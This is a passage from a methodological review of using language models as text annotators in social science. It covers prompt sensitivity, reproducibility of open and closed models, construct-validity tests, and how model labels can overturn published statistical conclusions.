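The best and worst of six models given the same plain prompt differed by more than 0.15 in average F1, and a different model came first on each task. GPT OSS, the smallest, tied for the best average, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, did worst.

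The researchers then added labelled examples, a sentence describing the model as an expert political scientist, or an instruction to reason step by step. Averaged over the models, the last two made almost no difference, but this hides large changes in both directions:

| Addition to the prompt | Model and task | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | DeepSeek R1, climate speeches | 0.39 | 0.68 |
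| Expert description | Llama 3.1, climate speeches | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1, climate speeches | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1, economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Llama's fall to 0.23 looks like a breakdown rather than a slightly different reading of the sentences, because giving every sentence the most common answer would score between 0.38 and 0.47 on each of the climate task's three questions. Two of the questions apply to only about 112 and 45 sentences, so a few changed labels can move the result a lot. The models ran at their default temperatures, mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, which adds some random variation between runs.

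These figures show how much accuracy can vary with the model and prompt, but they do not measure model reliability. Two equally accurate models can still disagree on many texts, so measuring agreement requires comparing their labels text by text.

### A hundred prompts with similar ratings

Asirvatham and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. They used GPT to rewrite GABRIEL's standard rating prompt in 100 styles, including a 32-word version and a 563-word version in mock-archaic English. They then used each version to rate 300 passages from State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, and correlated the ratings with those from the standard prompt. The average correlation was 0.76 for isolationism and between 0.84 and 0.98 for the other nine attributes, and short prompts did about as well as long ones.

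They also wrote 100 versions of each attribute's definition and compared the ratings with those from the attribute's name alone. Correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99, except for anger towards the other party, where the correlation was 0.64. Few of the passages express such anger, which may explain the lower correlation. They conclude that researchers don't need to search for the perfect prompt as long as the attribute is clear.

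This result is compatible with the others partly because the studies changed different things. Asirvatham and colleagues tried to keep the meaning fixed, while Gunes and colleagues gave the model more information about the task. GABRIEL's ratings also change a lot when the definition changes. Invented tweets praising wildlife averaged 85.4 for being pro-environment when the prompt gave no definition, and 6.1 when it counted only support for clean energy. Researchers want ratings to change with a new definition but not with a paraphrase. The two are hard to tell apart when a prompt leaves its categories undefined, as Liu's did, because each wording can suggest different boundaries between them.

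The studies also used different models, with most of the GABRIEL paper's results coming from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Liu's from two small models released in 2024. Liu's weaker model was more sensitive to the prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy on TREC between prompts was 0.097 for Llama and 0.068 for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that better models vary less between prompts, but the evidence is mixed. In McLaren and colleagues' tests, prompt style made little difference to Qwen 3 but changed the results of other models from the same year. A clear answer would require running the same paraphrases on old and new models.

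The choice of statistic explains another part of the gap. A correlation of 0.93 sounds far better than 71 per cent agreement, but it still allows many labels to change. If two sets of ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution and the researcher labels the higher-scoring half of each as populist, the share of texts that change class is:

share changed = arccos(correlation) / π

This gives 12 per cent for a correlation of 0.93 and 23 per cent for 0.76. A shift in level can also move many speeches across a cutoff without changing the correlation.

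A change that alters many individual labels may hardly affect their average. Suppose rewording the prompt changes 10 of 100 labels. If five speeches are newly labelled populist and five lose that label, the share of populist speeches stays the same. If all ten are newly labelled populist, the share rises by 10 percentage points. The two prompts agree on 90 per cent of labels in both cases, so researchers who report shares or group differences should also compare those across prompts, especially since the choice of prompt can change the result of a statistical test.

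### Models that change or disappear

A researcher needs the same model to repeat a measurement exactly a few years later, but companies that sell access to closed models can alter or withdraw them without notice. Stoltz and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found changes in OpenAI's models even within the same version. So a researcher who gets different labels from an old prompt can't tell whether the cause is a change in the model, random variation or a mistake in the original work.

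A researcher who uses an open-weight model can save the weights and share them with anyone who wants to repeat the study. Stoltz and colleagues therefore advise social scientists to start with small, open models. Open weights are enough to repeat a measurement, but checking whether the model saw the test texts in training also requires the training data. Only a few developers publish their training data, including the non-profits EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI.

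A model's name alone does not identify the version. McLaren and colleagues were puzzled that DeepSeek R1 did better with 8 billion parameters than with 14 or 32 billion, and found that DeepSeek had built the 8-billion version from a Llama model and the next larger ones from Qwen models. The model names in Ollama, the program they used to run the models, do not include this information. Ollama also uses a temperature of 0.8 when a model's documentation does not give one. The weights come in different numerical precisions, because storing fewer digits saves memory. McLaren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the exact version, its size and precision, the full prompt, the sampling settings, any examples and the hardware.

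Asirvatham and colleagues, whose package relies on OpenAI's models, do not aim for exact reproducibility. They argue that neither human coders nor models that sample their answers can guarantee it. If students graded speeches ten years ago and their codebook and grades survive, a new team can grade the same speeches and measure how closely it matches the old one, even though nobody can rerun the original team. Users of closed models can do the same by keeping every prompt and score along with a set of gold labels, then testing the replacement model on the same texts. This shows whether the new model is about as accurate, though not why a particular speech has a different score.

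An open model may be slightly less accurate, as Qwen3.8-27B was compared with GPT-6 Luna in one of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests. A saved copy of a model also keeps its errors, so a copy that mislabels satire will mislabel it in the same way in every replication.

### What averaging repairs

Instead of choosing one prompt, a researcher can use several and average the ratings or take a majority vote. Suppose each prompt's rating of a speech is wrong by a shared error b, plus a random error with standard deviation s that is independent between prompts. With k prompts, the typical error of the average is:

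RMSE = √(b² + s² / k)

If the error shared by all prompts (b) is 1 point and the error specific to each prompt (s) is 2 points, the error of the average is 2.24 points with one prompt, 1.34 with five and 1.10 with 20. Adding more prompts can't bring it below 1 point, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

Majority voting can make shared errors worse. Suppose 80 of 100 speeches are ordinary, and each prompt has a 70 per cent chance of labelling one correctly. The other 20 are satires of populists, which the model tends to take literally, so each prompt has only a 30 per cent chance. If the prompts err independently on each speech, a vote of five gives:

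| | One prompt | Vote of five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speeches labelled correctly | 70% | 84% |
| Satires labelled correctly | 30% | 16% |
| All speeches labelled correctly | 62% | 70% |
| Agreement with a second researcher using the same method | 58% | 73% |

The vote makes the labels more reproducible and more accurate overall, but less accurate on the satires. If satire is more common in one country's press than in another's, a comparison of the two countries could become more biased even as overall accuracy and agreement improve.

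Liu found that voting across prompts raised agreement sharply on TREC. For GPT-4o mini, agreement rose from 0.71 between single prompts to nearly 0.9 between votes of five prompts and 0.95 between votes of ten. Part of this rise may come from overlap, because two groups of ten drawn at random from the same 20 prompts would share five on average. Liu warns that voting can reinforce a model's systematic mistakes.

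Averaging over different models removes more error than averaging over prompts for one model, as long as the models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. In Törnberg's dialect experiment, for example, nearly all the models had the same bias, so a vote among them would keep it.

Disagreement between models is still useful for deciding which texts people should label. Gunes and colleagues describe an earlier study by two of them that got its best results by keeping the models' label where several models agreed and having people label the rest. Researchers who do this still need to hand-label a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

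## Tests of whether the score measures the intended concept

Scores that hardly change between runs and match human coders can still measure the wrong thing. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored the daters' attraction to each other. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of scores correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pair had exchanged contact details. The raters and the model treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. A researcher who had only the human ratings would have counted this shared mistake as evidence that the model worked.

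### Kinds of validity

No single test establishes construct validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. The table sorts this evidence into Desai and colleagues' categories, with invented examples for a score of how populist a speech is.

| Kind of validity | What the researcher checks | Example for populism |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the scores look plausible | The highest-scoring speeches read as populist, and routine budget speeches score near 0 |
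| Convergent | Whether the scores agree with an accepted measure of the same construct | The scores correlate with trained coders' grades |
| Discriminant | Whether the scores respond to a related but different construct | A fierce attack on the budget that never mentions a corrupt elite scores low |
| Predictive | Whether the scores go with outside facts that should accompany the construct | High-scoring parties attract more voters who distrust parliament |
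| Hypothesis | Whether the scores fit an established theory | Parties score higher after they lose power, if the theory predicts this |
| Content | Whether the scores cover every part of the construct | Both anti-elitism and praise of ordinary people raise the score |

A score can pass a validity check for the wrong reason. If parties score higher after losing power, the model may be measuring populism or just how harshly a speech attacks the government. A budget speech that is harsh but not populist separates the two explanations, because only a model that measures harshness would give it a high score.

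Poor discriminant validity can create false findings. Pita cites a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models applied 19 codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the codes, the models' errors varied with the speaker's characteristics. For low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to reverse the real relationship. A classifier trained on sociologists' labels had biased errors on only one code, so the task was not too hard.

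Authors use different names for these checks, so readers need to look at what each study compared. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, Bunt, Goddard and colleagues had GPT-4o code diaries, Reddit conversations and complaints to British hospitals. They hand-labelled 1,500 texts for each task, developed the prompts on a third of them and tested the final prompts on the rest. They call this comparison with human labels a test of predictive validity, while Desai and colleagues would call it a test of convergent validity.

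### What published studies check

In the journals that Desai and colleagues surveyed, most researchers checked only whether the model's output agreed with a reference. Researchers compared the two in 38 of the 50 tasks (39 by another count in the same paper). Of the 42 tasks with any reported check, 28 had only one kind of check. One team had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the concept most central to its question.

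Researchers often compared the model with a weak reference. In 16 tasks the reference was another computer method, sometimes alongside human labels. In 8 of these, it was an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words in categories such as anger or family, and in 6 of the 8 the researchers had not checked that the tool worked on their texts. If a word counter misses sarcasm, a model that also misses it will agree with the counter more often than a model that catches it. Researchers used human labels as the reference in 30 tasks, but in 6 of these they did not report how well the coders agreed.

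Thirteen of the 27 papers lack definitions, which also makes a discriminant test hard to design. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive but didn't specify whether, for example, a rude joke about a politician should count.

Discarding texts can also damage validity. In one study, researchers dropped posts that triggered the model's content filter. If the most offensive posts trigger the filter most often, a study of offensiveness loses its most relevant cases, and agreement on the remaining posts won't reveal the loss. Desai and colleagues found that few papers explained how the researchers turned replies into labels.

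### Stable scores and unrelated survey answers

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared a model's scores with the writers' answers to a survey. The data came from a European Commission consultation of organisations and citizens on regulating artificial intelligence. Of 857 submissions, 348 contained both a free text and survey answers on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions covered concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions.

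The model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored each text on the same three topics, also from 0 to 5. Five runs gave nearly identical scores, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement between repeated ratings) above 0.99. The correlations with the survey were close to zero:

| Model's score for the text | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
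| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

A valid set of scores would have high correlations on the diagonal, where the topics match, and lower ones elsewhere. Here the score for rights correlates almost as strongly with the survey answers on explainability as with those on rights. With 348 texts, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1, so 0.18 is not reliably different from 0.16, nor 0.03 from zero.

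Random error cannot explain the low correlations. Unreliable measurement lowers an observed correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the survey answers)

The model's reliability is about 0.994. Even if the survey answers had a reliability of only 0.5, the true correlation for rights would be 0.177 / √(0.994 × 0.5) = 0.25, which is still weak.

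Part of the problem is that the questions differed. The prompt's question was "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while the survey question was how concerned the respondent was. Nearly every organisation that wrote about safety expressed concern, so the model's scores could not separate mild worry from strong worry. Organisations also write public submissions for reasons other than reporting an attitude, such as persuading officials or reassuring customers.

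The study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the model misreading the texts and how much from the texts not revealing what their writers reported in the survey. Having human coders score the same submissions would help. If their scores also failed to match the survey, changing the model would not solve the problem.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth either. They argue that the scores may still usefully measure how strongly organisations stress a risk in public. The scores could therefore be valid for studying public messaging but not private opinion.

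The gap between text and survey also varied by group. On standardised scales, business associations scored 1.00 higher in their texts than in the survey, and public authorities scored 0.70 lower. Business associations may play up their concern in public, but the design does not test this. Since the two measures are almost unrelated, a group can have a positive gap simply because it reported less concern than average in the survey.

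### Removing the relevant passages

A model could also give a speech a high score for environmentalism because the speaker sounds left-wing. To test for this kind of shortcut, Asirvatham and colleagues removed the environmental content and checked whether the score fell. GPT wrote 1,000 campaign speeches for Labour members of the British Parliament, with nothing about the environment, and 1,000 separate pro-environment paragraphs. It then rated each speech with and without an added paragraph:

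| Attribute (0–100) | With the environmental paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-environment | 93.5 | 2.2 |
| Left-wing | 97.1 | 93.8 |

Without the paragraph, the speeches' pro-environment rating fell by 98 per cent, although they remained almost as left-wing. If the model had based the rating on the speaker's general politics, these speeches would still have scored well above zero.

The test was repeated on real material, reports about local business regulation in US counties that GPT had compiled from the web. GPT cut the environmental passages but left everything else, including the county's name. The average rating for restrictive environmental regulation fell by 81 per cent, while the rating for high business taxes changed by less than 10 per cent.

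The remaining 19 per cent could come from guessing or from passages that GPT failed to cut. To separate these, Asirvatham and colleagues also rated how much environmental content was left in each report, then estimated how strongly this leftover content raised the ratings. The corrected rating is:

corrected rating = original rating − rating after cutting + δ × leftover content

Here δ is the number of rating points that each point of leftover content adds. Suppose a report scored 60 originally and 12 after the cuts, with leftover content of 15 and a δ of 0.6. The leftover passages account for 9 of the 12 points (0.6 × 15), so the model presumably guessed the other 3. Subtracting those 3 from the original 60 gives a corrected rating of 57. On the real reports, corrected and original ratings were closely related (R² = 0.86), so Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that the correction may be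 unnecessary.

The drop in ratings after the cuts is good evidence that the ratings depend on the relevant passages, but weaker evidence that the model interprets those passages correctly. If a model gave 93 to any speech mentioning the environment, even one that mocked environmentalists, its ratings would also fall to about 2 after the cuts. Researchers could detect this error by adding an anti-environment paragraph to some of the speeches.

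Cutting the passages also doesn't test whether the model uses the surrounding speech to interpret them. The model might rate a vague promise about "protecting our countryside" higher in a Labour speech than in a Conservative one, yet rate both speeches near zero once the promise is removed. A researcher could test this by putting identical paragraphs into speeches by different parties. Törnberg's experiment with two dialects used this kind of design.

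### Covering the whole construct

A model can also miss some of the ways people express a construct. Low, Mair and colleagues developed a test for this in *Text Psychometrics*, using the language of mental health crises. Clinicians judged which phrases were highly typical of a construct, such as "I'm a burden" for the feeling of being a burden to others, and the test measures the share of these phrases that a model recognises. Typical phrases may be rare in an ordinary test set, so a model can miss them and still score well.

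They compared several methods on conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service, using the counsellors' own record of which of 13 issues each person had raised. Four methods had the same average ROC area of 0.82 but recognised very different shares of the typical phrases:

| Method | ROC area | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
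| LIWC word counts, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Google's Gemma 7B, prompted | 0.82 | 91% |
| Similarity to all typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |

The similarity methods compare numerical representations of the conversation's clauses and the phrases. The perfect result in the last row is expected, because the method already contained the test phrases. Gemma 7B fell well below its average on some issues and recognised only half of the phrases for one. On Reddit posts, GPT-4o recognised 94 per cent on average and at least 85 per cent for every issue.

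This test counts only missed phrases, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. The smaller Gemma 2B recognised 92 per cent of the phrases although its ROC area was only 0.61. A second list of phrases from neighbouring constructs would show whether a model also answers "yes" to phrases it should reject. For example, "I'm anxious" should not count as feeling like a burden.

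Low and colleagues also scored conversations for 49 known risk factors for suicide and used the scores to predict whether the service would call for emergency help. Of the 2,358 conversations in the test set, 206 ended with such a call. Predictions from the first three quarters of a conversation were about as good as those from all of it. They computed these scores with the similarity method, so the result does not show how well a prompted model would do.

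Mentions of lethal means were the best predictor, well ahead of depressed mood or hopelessness. However, the comparison group consisted of people whom counsellors had recorded as having suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or time frame, so lethal means predicted well partly because of how the researchers chose the two groups. An outside outcome is a stronger check when its definition does not include the construct being tested.

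### Splitting a construct into parts

Pita proposes replacing the single question "Is this text an example of the construct?" with several smaller ones. The researcher uses the theory to list the conditions a true case must meet and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The model answers each question and quotes the passage that supports its answer, and a stated rule combines the answers into a label.

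Applied to populism, the method might use these three questions:

- Does the speech present ordinary people as a virtuous, united group?
- Does it present an elite as corrupt?
- Does it set the people and the elite against each other?

An opposition speech about a corrupt minister would get a "yes" only to the question about an elite. If the rule requires three yeses, the speech is not labeled populist, and a reader can see why. If the model answered a single question instead, it might label the same speech populist without recording the reason.

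Pita has the researcher fit a statistical model to human labels instead of simply setting the rule in advance. The model gives each question a weight, and the researcher compares the weights with the theory. If the question about a corrupt elite had a weight of 2.8 and the other two had weights near zero, the label would depend almost entirely on attacks on elites. The researcher would then rewrite the questions or divide the construct differently and fit the rule again.

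The paper contains no data, and Pita promises a demonstration in later work. The model could still answer each small question by a shortcut, and a quoted passage does not prove that the model relied on it. The weights come from human labels, so if the coders had counted every attack on an elite as populism, a lopsided weight would reflect their mistake. Pita accepts that a lopsided weight could point to a fault in either the coders or the instrument.

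Chen's method scored depression by counting symptoms. In one of the two collections, clinical cutoffs matched the gold labels less well than fitted cutoffs did. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a cutoff they can justify and one that matches their coders' labels.

In an earlier paper, *From Traces to Measures*, Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024) suggest asking a model several related questions about each text, as a personality test asks several questions about one trait. They adapted seven items from a published scale of how sure people are of their attitudes. Four concern whether the attitude of the text's author is clear in their own mind, and three concern whether the author believes it is the correct attitude to have.

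The researcher collects ratings for all seven items and first runs a factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together. These items should form two groups. If they form only one, the model is not distinguishing clarity from correctness. The researcher then checks how consistent the items in each group are. A common statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha (unrelated to Krippendorff's), which in its standardised form is:

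alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. When r is 0.5, alpha is 0.80 for four items and 0.92 for twelve, so a long list of prompts can look consistent even when the prompts are only moderately related. Simons and colleagues prefer the omega statistic, which needs fewer assumptions.

Checks of consistency across items require no gold labels, so they are an easy first step, but they can only show that the items measure something in common. If the model rated every emphatic author as certain on all seven items, the items would be highly consistent, but the score would measure emphasis rather than certainty. Simons and colleagues therefore propose comparing the scores with outside evidence as a last step. They treat human labels as another imperfect indicator of the construct, which should correlate with the model's scores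 but does not define the right answer. They did not test this workflow on data.

### Whether the model follows the researcher's definition

A researcher who writes a definition needs to know whether the model uses it or relies on the ordinary meaning of the label. Agreement with coders cannot show this, because the definition and the ordinary meaning usually give the same answer. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) kept the category names but swapped the definitions, so that the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". A model that follows the codebook should then label a march as a "rally".

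They tried ten different swaps on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, using Mistral-7B, a small open model. The last column shows how often a model would follow the swapped definition by guessing at random among the labels:

| Dataset | Categories | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports, United States | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
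| Political violence, Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 2.0% |

For the other texts, the model gave a different label or an unreadable answer. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, followed the swapped definition on 24.5 per cent of texts in the first two datasets and on none of the manifesto sentences. Mishra and colleagues tested only one swap, on 200 texts per dataset.

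Fine-tuning on human labels made the models more accurate but generally no better at following the definitions. The share of original labels they matched rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. The share of their answers that followed the swapped definition rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points.

Labelled examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than definitions. Adding the 20 most similar labelled reports raised Mistral's weighted F1 on political violence from 0.548 to 0.774. Giving each report the most common label among those 20 reports, without any language model, achieved about nine tenths of this gain, so the improvement came mainly from the labels of similar reports.

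A researcher who changes a definition in a codebook also has to relabel the examples. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled the examples to match.

The audit is a severe test because even a person who found the definition of a march under the heading "rally" would probably assume a misprint. A model's failure to follow such a definition therefore does not show that it ignores sensible ones. Mishra and colleagues also tested only open models, mostly small ones.

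Asirvatham and colleagues' invented tweets about the environment were an easier test, and the ratings did follow a definition of "pro-environment" that covered only clean energy. A definition of "pro-nature" that covered only plants and landscapes worked less well. Wildlife tweets still averaged 31.2, though some of them also mention trees.

The two results are compatible, because narrowing a word to part of its usual meaning is an ordinary instruction, while giving it the meaning of another word contradicts what the model learned in training. Most codebooks lie between these extremes. ACLED, for example, defines a protest almost as usual but excludes violent protesters. If 5 per cent of the events in a collection involve violent protesters, a model that ignored the exclusion could still label 95 per cent of the collection correctly. To test whether the model follows the rule, a researcher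 has to collect events where the codebook and ordinary usage disagree and measure accuracy on those alone.

Researchers can also reduce the influence of a label's ordinary meaning by using a neutral name such as "category 3". According to Mishra and colleagues, Halterman and Keith's earlier work on codebooks found that replacing informative names with generic ones can change performance substantially, as can swapping definitions or removing parts of the codebook. Accuracy may fall without informative names because a good name gives the model useful information. A large drop would show that the model had been relying on the name more than on the definition.

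Desai and colleagues think a precise definition of the concept is worth writing even if the researcher leaves it out of the prompt, mainly because it lets the researcher check whether the scores match the concept.

### The same standards for human coders

One objection to these tests, which some evidence supports, is that human coding rarely passes them either. Desai and colleagues found undefined concepts in the instructions for human coders as well as in prompts. Low and colleagues point out that psychologists routinely test questionnaires for many kinds of validity but judge text-analysis methods mainly by how well they predict human labels, without examining the labels themselves. In the speed-dating study, human raters made the same mistake as the model.

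It is fair to object to treating human labels as the final standard, because a model that matches poorly validated labels shares their flaws. But this does not justify testing models less. If human coding also has weak validity, a study that replaces the coders with a model has two untested instruments, the human coding and the model.

Errors are also easier to notice with a team of human coders, because their disagreements show which texts are difficult and they can explain their choices. Researchers can ask a model to explain its label, but Low and colleagues warn that the explanation may not describe how the model chose the label.

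Human coders sometimes share an understanding of a construct that models lack. Pita cites a study of moral language in which the best human annotator had an F1 of 0.67 with the other annotators on appeals to authority, while the best model reached 0.25. It would be hard to attribute this gap to disagreement among the coders.

Another reason to test models more strictly than human coders is that models are easier to test. A researcher can have a model rate 1,000 speeches, remove the relevant passages and have the model rate them again in an afternoon. Coders might remember the missing passages, so the same test on people needs two separate groups. Testing people on even 50 speeches would be useful for comparison. If coders gave the shortened speeches an average of 15 for environmentalism and the model gave them an average of 2, the model would have done better on this test than the coders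 the researcher had been using as the standard.

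## Repeating published statistical tests with model labels

Researchers usually label texts to test a hypothesis, such as whether opposition parties give more populist speeches than governing parties. A model's labels can match human labels well overall and still change the result of the test, for example if most of the errors are in one party's speeches. The most direct check is to rerun a study's test with a model's labels in place of the human labels and compare the conclusions.

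### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

By convention, researchers call a difference between groups statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. In the invented examples below, two parties gave 1,000 speeches each, and the figures are the shares labelled populist for party A and party B:

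| Error | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| False finding (Type I) | 15% and 16%, not significant | 15% and 22%, significant |
| Missed finding (Type II) | 20% and 12%, significant | 15% and 13%, not significant |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | 20% and 12%, significant | 11% and 17%, significant |
| Wrong size (Type M) | 20% and 12%, significant | 18% and 14%, significant |

Attenuation leads to missed findings and underestimated effect sizes. False findings and wrong signs are more likely when the error rates differ between the groups being compared.

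### Testing 2,361 hypotheses again

The largest study of these errors is *Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They use "hacking" to mean that a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

They first reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that tested language models on social science labelling or gave advice about it. Of these, 85 recommended using models as annotators, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those did not address model validation. By their count, only four papers mentioned that labelling errors could lead to wrong statistical conclusions.

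The main study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 public datasets, including tweets, party manifestos, news articles and survey answers. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts at a temperature of 0, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

Each of the 2,361 hypotheses was about a difference between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half of the groups came from information in the original datasets, such as the author's gender or party. The others came from keywords, text length or random splits. For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran a logistic regression with the human labels, then repeated it with the labels from every model and prompt.

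| Labels | False findings | Missed findings | Wrong signs | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false-finding rate is the share of comparisons with no significant difference in the human labels that had a significant difference in the model's labels. The other two rates are shares of the comparisons that were significant in the human labels. The overall risk is the average of the false-finding rate and the sum of the other two rates, which for GPT-4o is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2 = 31.2 per cent.

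The smallest models did little better than random labels. Tests run on random labels rarely produce a false finding, because the labels are unrelated to the groups being compared, but these tests also miss nearly every real difference.

Even when a model's labels showed a significant difference in the right direction, the size of the difference was wrong by 41 to 77 per cent on average, depending on the model. Only 2.7 per cent of the differences that GPT-4o correctly detected were within 10 per cent of the size calculated from the human labels.

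A researcher could usually get a desired result by choosing the model and prompt. Of the comparisons with no significant difference in the human labels, 94.4 per cent became significant with at least one combination of model and prompt. Of those with a significant difference, 98.1 per cent lost significance with at least one combination, and 68.3 per cent reversed direction with at least one.

These figures partly reflect the number of attempts, since eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations. In 90 independent tests, each with the normal 5 per cent chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 99 per cent. With only the seven best models, a false finding was possible for 69.7 per cent of the comparisons.

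### Which comparisons go wrong

Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see what predicted a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15 per cent of the variation, and the figures below are shares of that 15 per cent:

| Predictor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the original comparison was significant | 56.6% |
| The labelling task | 20.8% |
| How far the p-value was from 0.05 | 10.2% |
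| The model's weighted F1 | 7.7% |
| Zero-shot or few-shot prompt | 0.1% |
| Short or detailed prompt | 0.01% |

The best and worst prompts for the same model and task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average, in line with the low prompt reliability that Liu found. The last two rows don't show that wording has little effect, because the regression didn't measure paraphrasing and held F1 constant, so any gain that a better prompt brought by raising accuracy is counted under F1.

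Results close to p = 0.05 were the least reliable. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, model labels produced a false finding nearly 70 per cent of the time. This is partly because a p-value of 0.051 counts as no difference and 0.049 as a difference, so a few changed labels can switch the conclusion. Researchers who have only model labels can treat a p-value near 0.05 as a warning, because errors were also most common when the p-value from the model labels was in that range. However, errors were still frequent at p-values far from 0.05.

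The overall risk ranged from about 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent for some tasks on ideology and factual accuracy. Labels with a high F1 could still lead to a wrong conclusion. On one task with children's essays, some labels had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but an overall risk of 50 per cent. This may be because weighted F1 can hide poor labelling of a rare class.

Agreement between human coders had no significant relationship with the risk of wrong conclusions. On most of the five tasks where Baumann and colleagues could apply Calderon and colleagues' test, models that agreed more closely with individual coders led to fewer wrong conclusions, but some models that passed the test still led to unreliable conclusions.

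### How good the human reference is

Baumann and colleagues treat the result from human labels as correct. They dropped texts on which the coders disagreed, so the labels they kept are fairly reliable. The remaining texts are probably also easier to label than those in a typical collection, which would make the models look better than they are in practice.

A bigger problem is that a nonsignificant result does not mean there is no difference. If a small but real difference has a p-value of 0.08 with the human labels and 0.04 with the model's, the study would count the model's result as a false finding. If the p-values were reversed, the study would count the model's result as a missed finding, even though the two estimates might be almost the same.

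Baumann and colleagues tested whether the estimates from model labels and human labels differed significantly. The estimates did differ for 58 to 66 per cent of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. For the rest, the two estimates did not differ significantly from each other, but only one of them was significant at the 0.05 level. The estimates also differed significantly for 21 to 28 per cent of the conclusions that the study counted as right.

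In a second check, they estimated how likely each difference was to be real and recalculated the error rates. The overall risk hardly changed, but GPT-4o's false-finding rate rose by about 12 percentage points, while its rates of missed findings and wrong signs fell. The rates shifted because many of the barely significant results from human labels were probably due to chance.

About a third is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often model and human labels lead to different verdicts at p = 0.05, but it overstates how often they give substantially different answers. The study also doesn't measure how often a second team of human coders would have overturned the first team's conclusions, which would be the fairest comparison.

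### Evidence from newer models

The benchmark includes no models from 2026, and its best performer, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The risk fell as models grew, but by less among larger models. For Llama models, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk by about 14 points, while going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by 5. Newer models may do better, but the study doesn't show by how much.

*Benchmark Illusion* repeated two published studies with eight open-weight models. The first was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American pupils, in which trained people scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect size of 0.44 on social studies essays. Scores from all eight models also gave significant positive effects, but these were smaller, from 0.19 to 0.35. Random scoring errors could explain part of the gap, because they widen the spread of the scores and effect sizes are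 normally measured relative to that spread.

Choosing the model whose scores correlated best with the human scores would not have given the most accurate effect. GPT OSS 120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, but gave only a modest effect, while Gemma 3 27B, at 0.65, came closest to the human result.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. With human labels, the difference was about 0.24. Two GPT OSS models reproduced it, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite sign. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 29 to 66 per cent of the news fragments, so it is probably hard to define whether an item credits or blames officials.

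In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 models, including more recent ones up to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks where there was nothing to find. The models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, although the reviews predate the public release of AI writing tools. They also compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. Each model was run with 11 combinations of prompt and settings.

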